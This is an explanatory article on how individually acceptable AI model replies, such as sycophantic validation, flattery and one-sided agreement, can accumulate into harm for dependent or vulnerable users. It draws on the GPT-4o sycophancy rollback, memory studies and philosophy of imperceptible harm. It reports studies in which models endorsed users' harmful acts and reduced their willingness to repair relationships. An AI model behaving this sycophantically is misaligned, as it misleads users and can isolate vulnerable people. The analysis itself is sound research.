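# Cumulative small harms from AI assistants to dependent or vulnerable users

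## What counts as a small harm, and who depends on an assistant

An AI assistant is a conversational AI system that a person uses repeatedly. Some, such as ChatGPT, are general-purpose, while others, such as Replika, are companion apps that offer friendship or romance. An assistant's provider is the company that trains, configures or offers it. Safety tests mostly check an assistant's replies one at a time for dangerous instructions or encouragement of self-harm. These tests can miss cumulative harm, which is harm to a person from a series of replies, none of which would count as a serious failure on its own. Researchers worry most about people who rely heavily on an assistant or are vulnerable when they turn to it.

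*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites US survey estimates that 4% of adults use chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Among teenagers, the estimates are 16% for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. These figures include anyone who uses a chatbot in these ways at all, so the number who depend on one for comfort must be smaller.

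### Approval, sessions and memory

An assistant starts as a large language model, a program trained on a huge body of text to predict what comes next. The provider then trains it further to answer questions and follow instructions. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare candidate replies to the same message and mark the one they prefer, and training makes replies like the preferred ones more likely, as Anderson, Kumar and colleagues explain in *Position* (2026). Often the provider first trains a second model, called a "preference model", on the raters' choices to score new replies, then trains the assistant to produce replies that score highly. Sharma, McCain and colleagues note in *Who's in Charge?* (2026) that providers now also train on material that models generate from written specifications of good behaviour, but human feedback remains central.

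Raters judge a reply as soon as they read it. This is a fair test for a coding question, because the code either works or doesn't. But when someone asks whether to leave a marriage, the most pleasing reply may not be the most helpful, and the difference may take months to show. Anderson and colleagues argue that training on immediate approval therefore favours agreement and reassurance even when they don't help the user. The result is sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

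That is a position paper, but OpenAI has described something close to this mechanism in its own product. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried the model liked it, and OpenAI released the update based on the users' response. In its first notice, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in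 GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

A session is one continuous conversation, in which each of the assistant's replies can build on the text so far. The assistant can carry information into the next session only if it has memory. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes two kinds of memory in ChatGPT. A user can ask the system to remember a dietary preference, and it can also draw on past chats, so a passing remark about liking Thai food may shape a later suggestion for lunch. In June 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a version that updates its memories over time, as Gangwar reported in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* (2026). Deleting a conversation does not delete a memory that came from it, according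 to *Como ver o que o ChatGPT lembra sobre você* (2026), a guide to the settings from the Brazilian magazine Exame.

An assistant's memory is easy to confuse with its training. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) distinguishes three processes: adapting to the current conversation, retrieving stored information about the user, and changing the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. An assistant can adapt closely to one person over a year without any change to its parameters.

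Memory adds to the risk because a reply can affect later sessions. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) introduces the term "persistent sycophancy" for cases where an assistant accepts a user's claim, writes it down, and relies on the note in a later chat that has no access to the original conversation. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested memory systems on artificial conversations in which users voiced plausible misconceptions about science, medicine and morals. Sycophancy was up to 40% higher with the memory systems than when the models worked directly from the conversation. The researchers mainly suspect the step that turns a conversation into notes, which tends to keep the misconception and drop the correction. The effect may not be general, though. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that some models agreed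 more when given memory profiles, but Llama 4 Scout did not. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

### Small behaviours, reliance and vulnerability

A small behaviour is a feature of a single reply that would not count as a serious failure on its own. For example, a user shows the assistant a so-so wedding speech and the assistant calls it moving, or a user includes a wrong statistic in a question and the assistant answers without correcting it. Sharma and colleagues put the uncorrected statistic at the "mild" end of a scale for disempowerment potential, which they define as the capacity of a conversation to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, whether or not it did so. At the "severe" end, the assistant confirms a delusion. Praising one wedding speech does almost no harm. But someone who is told for two years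 that every draft is moving may lose the ability to tell a good draft from a bad one, which would be a cumulative harm.

Reliance is regular use of an assistant for a task or for support, whether that use is good or bad. Dependence is reliance that the user finds hard to reduce, or that has displaced abilities or relationships the user needs. A person who drafts every difficult email with an assistant relies on it. If the same person cannot answer a sister's text while the service is down, that looks like dependence. The definition is limited to abilities and relationships the user needs because people often lose skills to technology without being worse off. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS.

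The line between ordinary use and overreliance is a matter of judgment. Nguyen and colleagues call use overreliance when it becomes compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing. They don't set a threshold for the amount of use, because that would mean deciding how much comfort from a machine is too much. They also treat overreliance as distinct from harm. In conversations donated by adult users of Character.AI and Replika, they found signs of overreliance in 63.2% of the non-roleplay conversations and observable harm in 10.5%. The young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) described dependence in similar terms, as habitually using the chatbot for everything regardless of context, handing tasks over to it, and feeling distressed when it was unavailable.

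Vulnerability is a condition or circumstance that makes a given behaviour more likely to harm a person, or makes the harm more severe. A user with savings and a calm week ahead can enjoy reading "You deserve better than that job", but a user in the middle of a manic episode may resign the same evening. The reply is the same in both cases, so its text alone doesn't show which user is at risk. Vulnerability also changes over time, and a user who was steady in March may be bereaved in April.

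Cumulative harm tends to lack a complainant, a person who reports a harm and asks for someone to examine it or put it right. Sharma and colleagues point out that a person may act on an assistant's guidance, regret it later, and never return to the conversation to say so. A customer who loses money because an assistant invented a refund policy can quote the sentence to the provider, but people who complain of cumulative harm may have no single sentence to quote. Li and colleagues therefore want providers to accept reports that describe a sequence of exchanges.

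### One bad answer, one person, millions of people

In 2023 a New Zealand supermarket's AI meal planner recommended a recipe that would have produced chlorine gas. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, cite it as an example of direct physical harm from bad advice, but caution that such cases are anecdotal and often follow somewhat adversarial prompting. The recipe is equally dangerous to everyone who follows it, so anyone can recognise the fault without knowing anything about the customer, and the provider can reproduce and block it.

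Cumulative harm cannot be shown by pointing to a single reply. Nguyen and colleagues write that a supportive reply to a lonely user may be entirely right, while a long run of replies that only ever encourage withdrawal from other people may deepen that user's overreliance. To judge the run, a reviewer needs the trajectory, meaning the sequence of a user's exchanges with an assistant over time, along with the changes in the user and the system. The two sorts of harm can also combine, as when a user follows a plainly dangerous answer because months of agreeable ones have built up trust.

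Tiny effects spread across a population differ from cumulative harm, which builds up in one person. Suppose an assistant leaves each of ten million people very slightly more certain of an opinion they already held. None of them is noticeably worse off, yet public debate may suffer. Anderson and colleagues treat such effects as a separate problem, because a provider that measures each user's satisfaction will not see a loss of shared facts or a rise in polarisation. Cumulative harm can be grave even when only a hundred people suffer it, and a study of averages could miss all of them.

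Large headline numbers can blur this distinction. Sharma and colleagues used AI models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week of December 2025. Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of them, and about one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability in the user. They calculate that, at the first rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Because privacy restrictions confined the researchers to single transcripts, their data cannot show whether 76,000 different people would have one each or a smaller group would keep coming back. They also argue that repeated instances compound, because a person who acts on a distorted belief ends up in situations that reflect the distortion, but their measurements do not test this.

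### The user who asks about trust

Li and colleagues give the example of a person who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that others cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the person's distress, offers a plausible interpretation and breaks no content rule. Across sessions, however, the assistant may keep validating the same account of events, pick up which explanations the person accepts, and increasingly tailor its reassurance to them. The concern is whether the exchange encourages the person to reflect or gradually makes other explanations harder to consider.

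The small behaviour in this invented case is that the assistant accepts the user's reading of a quarrel without enough reason. A reviewer who reads any one of the transcripts will find a considerate reply to an upset person, and might well have written the same. The user is getting what they asked for and has no obvious reason to complain. The case is not meant to show that assistants in general behave this way, and the user may be right, since some people do have untrustworthy friends.

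### Where the concern came from

Gabriel and colleagues gave an early, full warning about slow harm from AI assistants in a book-length 2024 ethics report from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In a discussion of manipulation, they warn that "subtle behavioural shifts can accumulate" until a person's life has changed in ways that may look problematic. They fear that when a system continually optimises for something like engagement, nobody can easily tell whether it is learning what users want or steering them towards what serves its own objective.

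Their chapter on relationships describes harms that can occur without anyone manipulating the user. They argue that an assistant that always agrees gives its user no occasion to question an assumption, and that someone who gets used to such frictionless company may come to expect it of other people. They place emotional attachment on a spectrum. At one end is something like a child's fondness for a toy; at the other, the user finds it difficult or impossible to part with the assistant and may no longer decide freely. Users could reach that point, they say, even if the developer never intended it. They recommended that developers not design assistants to create emotional dependence, and called for research into the effects of repeated exposure. Their claims were largely predictions, based on news stories about companion apps, research on earlier technologies and analogies with human relationships.

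Two years later Li and colleagues turned the worry into a claim about safety assessment, which they call the trajectory neglect thesis. Trajectory neglect occurs when assessors concentrate on vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs or identifiable incidents, and so underestimate harms that depend on a history of use. Li and colleagues reject the inference that a system is safe for sustained use because testers found no unacceptable reply in a sample. Sampling longer conversations does not justify that inference if the testers still grade only the final answer.

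Li and colleagues give three reasons why these harms are hard to see. The first is salience. A tester can copy a dangerous answer and show it to others, but a gradual loss of confidence, or of willingness to hear another view, leaves no such clear record. The second, attribution, is a harder problem. If a user grows more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may be contributing to the isolation, the user may have turned to it because they were isolated, or both. The third is measurement. A test of outputs has a target and a scoring rule, but researchers studying people have to choose an outcome, a baseline and a length of time, and an average may hide a subgroup that is doing badly. Li and colleagues add that these difficulties are not evidence that the risk is absent. Their thesis is about what current assessments can detect, so it doesn't establish that the risk is present either,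 and it could be correct even if cumulative harm turned out to be rare.

Much of the argument relies on an analogy with social media, where every post in a feed can be permissible while the feed as a whole stays narrow. Li and colleagues use the comparison to find mechanisms worth testing, but they warn against treating repeated use as evidence of harm, since people also go back to things that help them. Studies of companion apps that they cite found momentary reductions in loneliness after use across a week, so a change in the user can be a good one. They argue that to establish harm, an assessor has to name an adverse outcome and examine how it relates to the use of the assistant. For the user who asks about trust, that outcome might be seeing friends less often than they would have without the assistant, which a collection of sympathetic replies could not establish.

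## How acceptable replies can add up to harm

A person who asks an assistant sixty times whether other people can be trusted may get sixty considerate replies and end up avoiding everyone, or may have no lasting effects. The outcome depends largely on how the effects of the replies combine. They can add up steadily, or do nothing visible until the total crosses a threshold. A reply can also change what the person asks next, so that each effect amplifies later ones, or its effect can fade before the next reply arrives. Real cases probably mix these forms, but the forms lead to such different outcomes that it is useful to consider them separately.

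### Four forms of accumulation

The easiest case to picture is simple addition, where each reply has the same small, lasting effect and sixty replies have sixty times the effect of one. A user who picks up one slightly wrong fact about tax law every week has fifty-two by the end of the year.

When harm occurs only past a threshold, most of the acts leading up to it seem harmless. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) describes a village that lives by fishing a small lake. The fish population can recover if everyone keeps to a limit, and it can still recover if a few people each take one extra fish. At some unknown point, somebody takes one too many and the population crashes. Similarly, a user might complain to an assistant about a friend for weeks and still go to dinner with that friend every Thursday, then cancel one week and not go back.

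Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, separates the impact of an act from the harm it causes. This helps to distinguish effects that add up from harms that occur only past a threshold. The impact is something like the voltage in a wire, which every contribution raises. The harm depends on the impact but can stay the same while the impact rises. For the user who asks about trust, the impact is a change in belief, and the harm might be the loss of a friendship. The friendship can end in one evening even if the belief shifted steadily over months.

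Feedback occurs when a reply changes the next request. Suppose the assistant agrees that a friend's silence was probably deliberate. The next day the user asks why the friend is being so hostile. The user now takes the hostility for granted, and an assistant that accepts the question as asked is less likely to dispute it. A saved memory that the friend is unreliable can have the same effect. Feedback can also help the user. If the assistant suggests phoning the friend and the call goes well, the next request may be about something else.

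Harm builds up less when the effects of replies fade. A night's sleep, a busy week or a kind word from a colleague can weaken a reply's effect, and the time between replies then matters more than their number.

### The trust example in numbers

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose the user starts out 10% confident that other people cannot be trusted, and each validating reply pushes that confidence up a little. Log-odds are a convenient measure of the push. The odds of a belief are the confidence for it divided by the confidence against it, so 10% confidence means odds of 1 to 9, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, about −2.20. On this scale independent pieces of evidence add together, and no amount of evidence can take confidence past 100%. If $S_n$ is the total shift in log-odds after $n$ replies, the user's confidence is

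$$p_n = \frac{1}{1 + 9e^{-S_n}}$$

If each reply adds 0.05 to the log-odds, it multiplies the odds by about 1.05. If these effects simply add up, the total after $n$ replies is $S_n = 0.05n$. For a user who starts at a probability of 10%, one reply raises it to about 10.5%, and sixty raise it to about 69%.

To include fading, suppose that 5% of the accumulated shift disappears at each step, before the new reply adds its 0.05. Then $S_n = 0.95\,S_{n-1} + 0.05$, so $S_n = 1 - 0.95^n$, and sixty replies bring the user only to about 22%. To include feedback instead, suppose that nothing fades and each shift is 2% larger than the last, because each question is a little more loaded. The shifts then sum to $2.5\,(1.02^n - 1)$, and sixty replies bring the user to about 97%.

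A threshold needs one more invented number. Say the user stops accepting invitations once confidence passes 50%.

| Assumption | Total shift after n replies | Confidence after 1 reply | Confidence after 60 replies | Reply that crosses 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple addition | 0.05n | 10.5% | 69% | 44th |
| Fading of 5% a step | 1 − 0.95ⁿ | 10.5% | 22% | none |
| Growth of 2% a step | 2.5 × (1.02ⁿ − 1) | 10.5% | 97% | 32nd |

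The first reply has the same effect on every row, so an assessor could not tell from that reply which row the user is on. The difference between 22% and 97% comes entirely from what happens between replies. Fading has an especially large effect because it caps the total shift. Once the shift reaches 1, the 5% that fades at each step cancels the 0.05 that each reply adds, and confidence stays at about 23% however long the series runs. If only 1% faded at each step, sixty replies would take the user to about 52%.

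The ceiling also depends on how often the person uses the assistant. Suppose the 5% fades each day. The same validating reply can never take the user past 23% if it comes once a day, but it can take them towards 69% if it comes three times a day, and it leaves them just under 12% if it comes once a week. In this model, heavy use is dangerous because it leaves the user too little time to recover between replies.

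The result in the simple-addition case also depends heavily on the assumption that the user treats every reply as new evidence. That would be reasonable if the replies came from sixty strangers who had each seen a different quarrel between the user and the user's friends. But an assistant that has been given one side of the same quarrel sixty times has hardly more information at the end than at the start, and a user who kept this in mind would stay close to 10.5%. The model therefore describes someone who mistakes repetition for confirmation. How many users do that, and how fast the effect fades in them, are empirical questions.

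### The no-difference argument

If the effects of replies simply add up, no single reply moves the user's confidence by more than about 1.25 percentage points, a change hardly anyone would notice in their own opinion. Philosophers have debated an argument about such small changes since at least the 1970s, usually using pollution or torture as the example. Applied to an assistant, the argument runs as follows.

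1. No single reply makes a noticeable difference to the user.
2. An act that makes no noticeable difference to anyone harms nobody.
3. An act that harms nobody is not wrong.
4. So no reply in the series is wrong.

People who judge each reply acceptable usually conclude that nothing wrong happened at all. Much of the dispute is about whether they can hold the first view without the second.

Parfit (1984) argues in *Reasons and Persons* that an effect can matter even if nobody notices it. He imagines a thousand wounded men suffering from thirst in a desert, and a thousand people who can each pour a pint of water into a cart. The water will be shared equally among the men, so each pint gives every man an extra thousandth of a pint, which is too little to notice. If a change too small to notice couldn't make a man's thirst less painful, then drinking 101 thousandths of a pint would relieve it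 no more than drinking 100, 102 no more than 101, and so on, until a whole pint relieved it no more than a tenth of a pint. Since this is absurd, Parfit concludes that pain can get better or worse by amounts too small to notice.

A critic could resist this argument by denying that "at least as bad as" carries over from one step to the next. Parfit thinks this would help the critic little, because the critic must still admit that the acts together make someone's pain much worse, and that each act may therefore be wrong as part of the set.

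Parfit's best-known case is the Harmless Torturers. Each of a thousand torturers presses a button once, and each press increases the current to a thousand victims by an imperceptible amount. After all the torturers have pressed, the victims are in severe pain, yet no torturer has made anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit believes that each torturer acts very wrongly. One explanation is that each adds a tiny amount of pain to a thousand lives, which adds up to a great deal. Another is that each belongs to a group that together inflicts severe pain. In his book, Parfit first recommended the group explanation because fewer people would dispute it.

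In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky identifies a gap in the group explanation by asking who belongs to the group. A torturer can say that his turn of the dial made no difference and so was never one of the acts that did the damage. Nefsky argues that membership of a group can't show what was wrong with his act until someone explains how the act could matter to the outcome, though she doesn't think he is innocent. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023), she still holds that this explanation has to come first and that other moral considerations can build on it.

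Parfit also suggested why the no-difference argument seems natural. In a small community, he wrote, anyone who did great harm would leave somebody with a complaint, so people could reasonably assume that all was well if nobody complained. He was thinking of harm spread thinly over millions of people, but harm spread thinly over one person's year can also go without complaint.

### Kagan's threshold and Nefsky's objection

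Kagan defends the more traditional view that an act is wrong because of what it does, and he argues that the individual contribution does make a difference, or at least might. His main example is a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold about 25. Most purchases change nothing. A shopper has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more birds, however, and so can expect to cause the suffering of one bird on average. In general, if $n$ acts together produce a harm $B$ and a benefit $g$, and any of them is equally likely to be the trigger, the expected net effect of one act is

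$$\frac{g - B}{n}$$

Dividing the total effect by $n$ makes it smaller but cannot change its sign. If sixty replies cause the user to lose a friendship but also give some comfort, each reply has an expected harm of a sixtieth of the loss and an expected benefit of a sixtieth of the comfort. Judging one reply by its expected effect therefore leads to the same conclusion as judging the series.

Kagan adds a refinement that applies to the trust example. Suppose the series ends after 44 replies. If any one of them had been missing, the user would have stayed below 50% and kept accepting invitations, so every reply mattered. If the series runs to 60, then 59 would have been enough, and leaving out any single reply wouldn't have saved the friendship. It would be odd to conclude that the assistant did less wrong in the longer series. Kagan judges an act by its expected effect at the time, when nobody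 knows how long the series will be or where the threshold lies.

This treatment needs a trigger, and the Harmless Torturers seem to have none. Kagan replies that there must be one. If someone asked the victim "Are you in pain?" at every setting of the machine, the answer would be no at the lowest setting and yes at the highest, so it would have to change at some setting. The change may be as slight as reporting mild discomfort eleven times in a hundred instead of ten. The victim may also not notice it when comparing neighbouring settings directly. Settings 66 and 67 could feel the same as each other, even though 67 feels different from 0 and 66 does not. Likewise, someone may see no change between last week's opinion of a friend and this week's, but see a large one after rereading a diary from January.

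Nefsky objected in a 2011 reply that Kagan had moved too quickly past the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough grains leaves no heap. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), a blog post that sides with Kagan, describes Nefsky's challenge as one about graded harms, where the morally important boundaries are so fuzzy that no single increment crosses them. If "in pain" is like "heap", a difference between the two ends of the series doesn't identify a step at which harm occurs. The objection applies equally to the user, because "distrustful" and "isolated" are at least as vague as "in pain".

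Philosophers have answered this argument in several ways. Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, distinguishes states that a person can't tell apart from states that are exactly equal. Two rooms can differ in temperature by less than a thermometer registers and still not be equally hot. If each setting were exactly as painful as the one before it, the last would be exactly as painful as the first, which it isn't. So at least one setting must be more painful than the one before it, whether or not the victim can identify it. Hedden allows that it may be indeterminate which one. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, agrees that Nefsky exposed serious shortcomings in Kagan's argument but holds that she did not show his conclusion to be false, since the leading theories of vagueness all imply a threshold.

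Nefsky has another worry, which does not depend on vagueness and seems harder to dismiss here. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), a post on the same blog, discusses a version of the Harmless Torturers with a single victim, in which each torturer gets a pleasant massage for taking part. Each torturer's expected contribution is a fraction of a barely perceptible pain, which the massage outweighs, so the torture seems justified. The post answers that even a tiny increase in pain can be a serious harm if it lasts long enough. An assistant's replies also bring a perceptible benefit each time, and comfort on sixty evenings may be worth quite a lot. But the user receives both the comfort and the harm, so weighing one against the other is less objectionable than weighing a torturer's massage against a stranger's pain.

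Another objection to the expected-harm reply is that people sometimes know they are nowhere near a threshold. Hedden discusses an example from the philosopher Mark Budolfson, in which a man prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month, sells about 15,000, and will print more only if sales pass 18,000. One extra purchase has almost no chance of changing how many he prints, because the surplus acts as a buffer. A user with a close family and a full diary has a similar buffer. Hedden responds that buffers move thresholds without removing them, and that the expected effect falls towards zero only for someone who knows in some detail where the threshold is. A provider rarely knows that about a given user, but across millions of users it can be fairly sure that some are close to a threshold.

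### Elga's lottery

All these replies to the no-difference argument depend on contested claims about pain, vagueness or chance. Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, tries to avoid relying on such claims. In his case, one victim is attached to a "discomfort machine", and a thousand people can each raise its power by one level. Level 0 causes no discomfort and level 1,000 is horrible. The no-difference argument needs two claims. The first, which Elga calls No Threshold, is that no level is worse for the victim than the level just below it. The second, which he calls Permissible, is that an act is permissible if only one person's well-being is at stake and the act leaves that person no worse off however things turn out.

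Elga shows that the two claims cannot both be true. Applied to the assistant instead of the machine, the argument compares two lotteries, each with sixty equally likely tickets. In the milder lottery, the tickets give the user from 0 to 59 validating replies. In the harsher lottery, each ticket gives one more reply, so they run from 1 to 60. If one more reply never leaves anyone worse off, then the user is no worse off in the harsher lottery whichever ticket comes up, and by Permissible it would be acceptable to switch the user from the milder lottery to the harsher one. Elga also assumes that if it is permissible to give a victim one prospect rather than another, that prospect is not worse for the victim.

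The lotteries are almost identical, though, since both contain the tickets for 1 to 59 replies, with the same chances. They differ only in the remaining 1 in 60 chance, which is a chance of no replies in the milder lottery and of all sixty in the harsher one. If sixty replies are much worse for the user than none, switching to the harsher lottery is plainly bad, which contradicts the claim that the switch leaves the user no worse off. The no-difference argument therefore fails, because either some extra reply does make things worse, or it can be wrong to do something that is guaranteed to make nobody worse off.

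This is a dominance argument, which compares options outcome by outcome to see whether one is at least as good in every case. It doesn't require finding the harmful step or trusting a victim's reports, and Elga points out that it is neutral on whether a sharp cutoff exists. It shows that the reasoning from "no single reply made a difference" to "every reply was permissible" is unsound, but not that any particular reply was impermissible. It also assumes that the end of the series is much worse than the beginning. Elga's example stipulates this through the design of the machine, but researchers would have to find out whether it is true of an assistant.

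### One agent, many turns

Most of this literature is about harms that many people cause together. Nefsky's torturers, Kagan's shoppers and the drivers who warm the climate are all separate people, and it is hard to say what any one of them did wrong. A series of AI replies to one person is different because a single provider's system writes all of them.

In Parfit's Bad Old Days case, which he introduces only as a step towards the Harmless Torturers, each of a thousand torturers has his own victim and turns a switch a thousand times. No single turn makes a perceptible difference, but by the end of the day the victim is in severe pain. Anyone who thinks imperceptible effects can't make an act wrong has to say that none of these torturers did wrong. Parfit calls this absurd. He explains the wrong by the total effect of what one person did, without appealing to a group or a theory of imperceptible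 pain.

Spiekermann makes the same distinction with carbon emissions. One short pleasure drive may not do perceptible harm, but a year of one person's driving can, and it is reasonable to assess the whole year. He finds the puzzle much harder, and more interesting, when the small acts come from different people. The argument for judging an assistant by whole trajectories starts from the easier version, because the repeated acts come from one source.

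The parallel may understate how much a provider controls. A provider makes a few decisions, about which signals to train on, what the system remembers and when to release it, and each decision shapes an enormous number of series of replies at once. If the shifts simply add up, a single change in training that raised the shift per reply from 0.01 to 0.05 would raise the user's confidence after sixty replies from about 17% to 69%, which is a noticeable difference. The premise that no act makes a noticeable difference is therefore much less plausible for a provider's decisions than for individual replies.

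How harm is distributed matters more than how many people it affects. *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* (McMahan, 2021) compares the Harmless Torturers with the Inflictors. Each of a thousand Inflictors gives a barely perceptible shock to a thousand people, but no two share a victim, so a million people each feel one faint pain. The total pain is the same in both cases, but none of the Inflictors' victims is in agony. McMahan judges the Inflictors' acts less seriously wrong because they don't contribute to a great harm to anyone. Tiny effects spread across a population resemble these shocks. Sixty pushes to one lonely person are closer to Parfit's Bad Old Days, in which each torturer gives a single victim all the shocks.

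The torturers are a poor match for an AI provider in two ways. They know what they are doing, whereas a provider may not intend its contributions, and whether it deserves blame for them is a separate question. The torturers also do their victims no good, while a supportive reply can be just what a person needs. The comparison shows how to count small effects from one source, but it gives no reason to think they are bad.

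In *Harm to Others* (1984), a book about what the state may forbid, the philosopher Joel Feinberg discusses "accumulative harms" such as air pollution, where many cars together do great damage although the exhaust of any one does no appreciable damage. Because banning every contribution would do more harm than the pollution, and permitting all of them would leave the damage unchecked, Feinberg favors regulation that sets a tolerable total and divides it fairly. A factory then does wrong by exceeding its share. Dividing the total is simpler for an AI assistant, because a single provider has nobody to share it with. Measuring the harm is more difficult, because a regulator can measure soot in the air, but a count of agreeable replies would be a poor measure of harm when many of them are deserved.

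### The user who chooses each conversation

Unlike a torturer's victim, the user has a say, because they open the app themselves. Their case is closer to the one in Warren Quinn's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990), in which a person wears a device that causes pain and has settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week the person may turn it up one setting in return for $10,000, but can never turn it back down. Neighbouring settings feel alike, so the money looks worth taking every week. Near the top, the person is in agony and would give back the whole fortune to return to 0.

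Each of the self-torturer's choices seems sensible compared with stopping that week, but together they lead to disaster. Quinn argues that a rational person should decide in advance on a reasonable place to stop, and then stop there even though the next turn looks as attractive as the last. A user in the trust example faces similar choices. It is reasonable to have tonight's conversation because it will bring some relief and change almost nothing, and the same is true tomorrow. The user can therefore choose every conversation without ever choosing the cumulative result.

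The user is better placed than Quinn's self-torturer in that the effect can fade. With the invented fading rate of 5% a day, a user who had reached 22% would be at about 12% after thirty days away. If the effects simply added up without fading, a month away would change nothing. But the user is worse placed in knowing less about the process. The self-torturer knows about the device and can see the numbers on the dial, and so can plan to stop at 100. Someone asking for advice about a friend may not know that anything is accumulating. The user also controls only whether to take another turn, while the provider decides how much each turn adds. The user's free choice doesn't show that the provider's contribution was harmless, just as the self-torturer's accepting the ten thousand dollars doesn't show that the current was harmless.

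### Other influences and changing models

Colleagues, family, news and bad luck also affect a user, whereas a torturer's victim feels only the current. In the invented model, a friend whose weekly phone call lowered the log-odds by 0.35 would cancel seven validating replies, and a real betrayal that added 1.0 would have the same effect as twenty of those replies. An observer who saw only the user's confidence rise from 10% to 69% could not tell whether sixty replies or three betrayals had caused it, and if it was the betrayals, the user might have learned something true. A user who grows distrustful may also stop answering the friend's calls, which would increase the assistant's influence even if its replies stayed the same.

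Other causes of a user's distress do not automatically excuse the assistant's contribution. In Parfit's Single Torturer case, natural causes have already put a thousand people in considerable pain when a man presses a button that makes each person's pain imperceptibly worse. Many people think he does nothing wrong, since he does not belong to a group of wrongdoers. In a later printing of *Reasons and Persons*, quoted by McMahan, Parfit firmly disagrees and asks why it should matter whether someone produces bad effects "jointly with other agents, or with Nature". McMahan agrees with Parfit. On this view, the assistant's contribution is equally wrong whether the rest of the user's distress came from a second chatbot, a cruel relative or an illness. The source does affect how much of the outcome anyone can attribute to the assistant, and if a user moves between three companies' apps, the small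 harms again come from several agents rather than a single provider.

The model may also change partway through the series. Providers sometimes update their models within days, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that thirty replies add 0.05 each and that an update then cuts the shift to 0.01 for each of the next thirty. The user is at about 33% when the update arrives and about 40% at the end. Someone who tested only the current model would find it nearly harmless, although most of the change in the user came from a version no longer in service. Because the provider is the same throughout, we can still ask how its product affected the user over the whole period, but answering would require records of which version wrote each reply.

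## Assistant behaviours that accumulate

In the trust example, the assistant kept accepting one side of a quarrel. An assistant can also put a kind tone ahead of accuracy, present itself as a friend, take over choices the user could manage, or answer ordinary sadness with a warning. Any of these can be reasonable in a single reply, but each could harm the user in a different way if repeated. Researchers have run large experiments on validation and warmth, but they know much less about people who let an assistant make their decisions.

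### Validating the user's account

Suppose a man tells an assistant that he skipped his brother's birthday because his brother had forgotten his, and asks whether that was fair. The assistant replies that it makes sense to protect his own feelings. In December he asks about skipping Christmas too, and gets much the same answer. Neither reply mentions how the brother might see things. Over time the man gets used to judging the quarrel from one side. Each occasion he misses also gives the brother a reason to keep his distance, which the man can report to the assistant as further evidence against his brother.

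*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "social sycophancy" for an assistant affirming the user's actions, outlook or self-image rather than a factual claim. It is hard to detect because there is no correct answer to check the reply against. A reply can even contradict the user and still be sycophantic. For example, if someone writes that they think they did something wrong, "You did what's right for you" contradicts them but tells them what they were hoping to hear.

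Their study, which appeared in Science in March 2026, first measured how common this is. The researchers gave 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers 11,587 prompts and compared the replies with human judgments. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One set of prompts consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The community had ruled against the poster in all of them, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. When statements described harmful acts, such as faking a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the acts 47% of the time.

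The headline figure of "49% more" is apparently a difference in percentage points. The gaps for the three sets of prompts were 48, 51 and 47 points, which average about 49. A relative increase can't be calculated for the Reddit posts, because the way the researchers chose them made the human rate zero. The rates leave out replies that took no explicit side. For the harmful acts, a typical model took a side in only about 1,400 of 6,560 replies, and the 47% applies to those. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that the findings hold under broader definitions that count implicit endorsement.

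The second part of the study tested how endorsement affects people, in three experiments with 2,405 US participants. In two, people imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their lives for eight turns with a model set up to either endorse or disapprove of their actions. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship. The table gives the difference between people who received endorsement and people who received disapproval.

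| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

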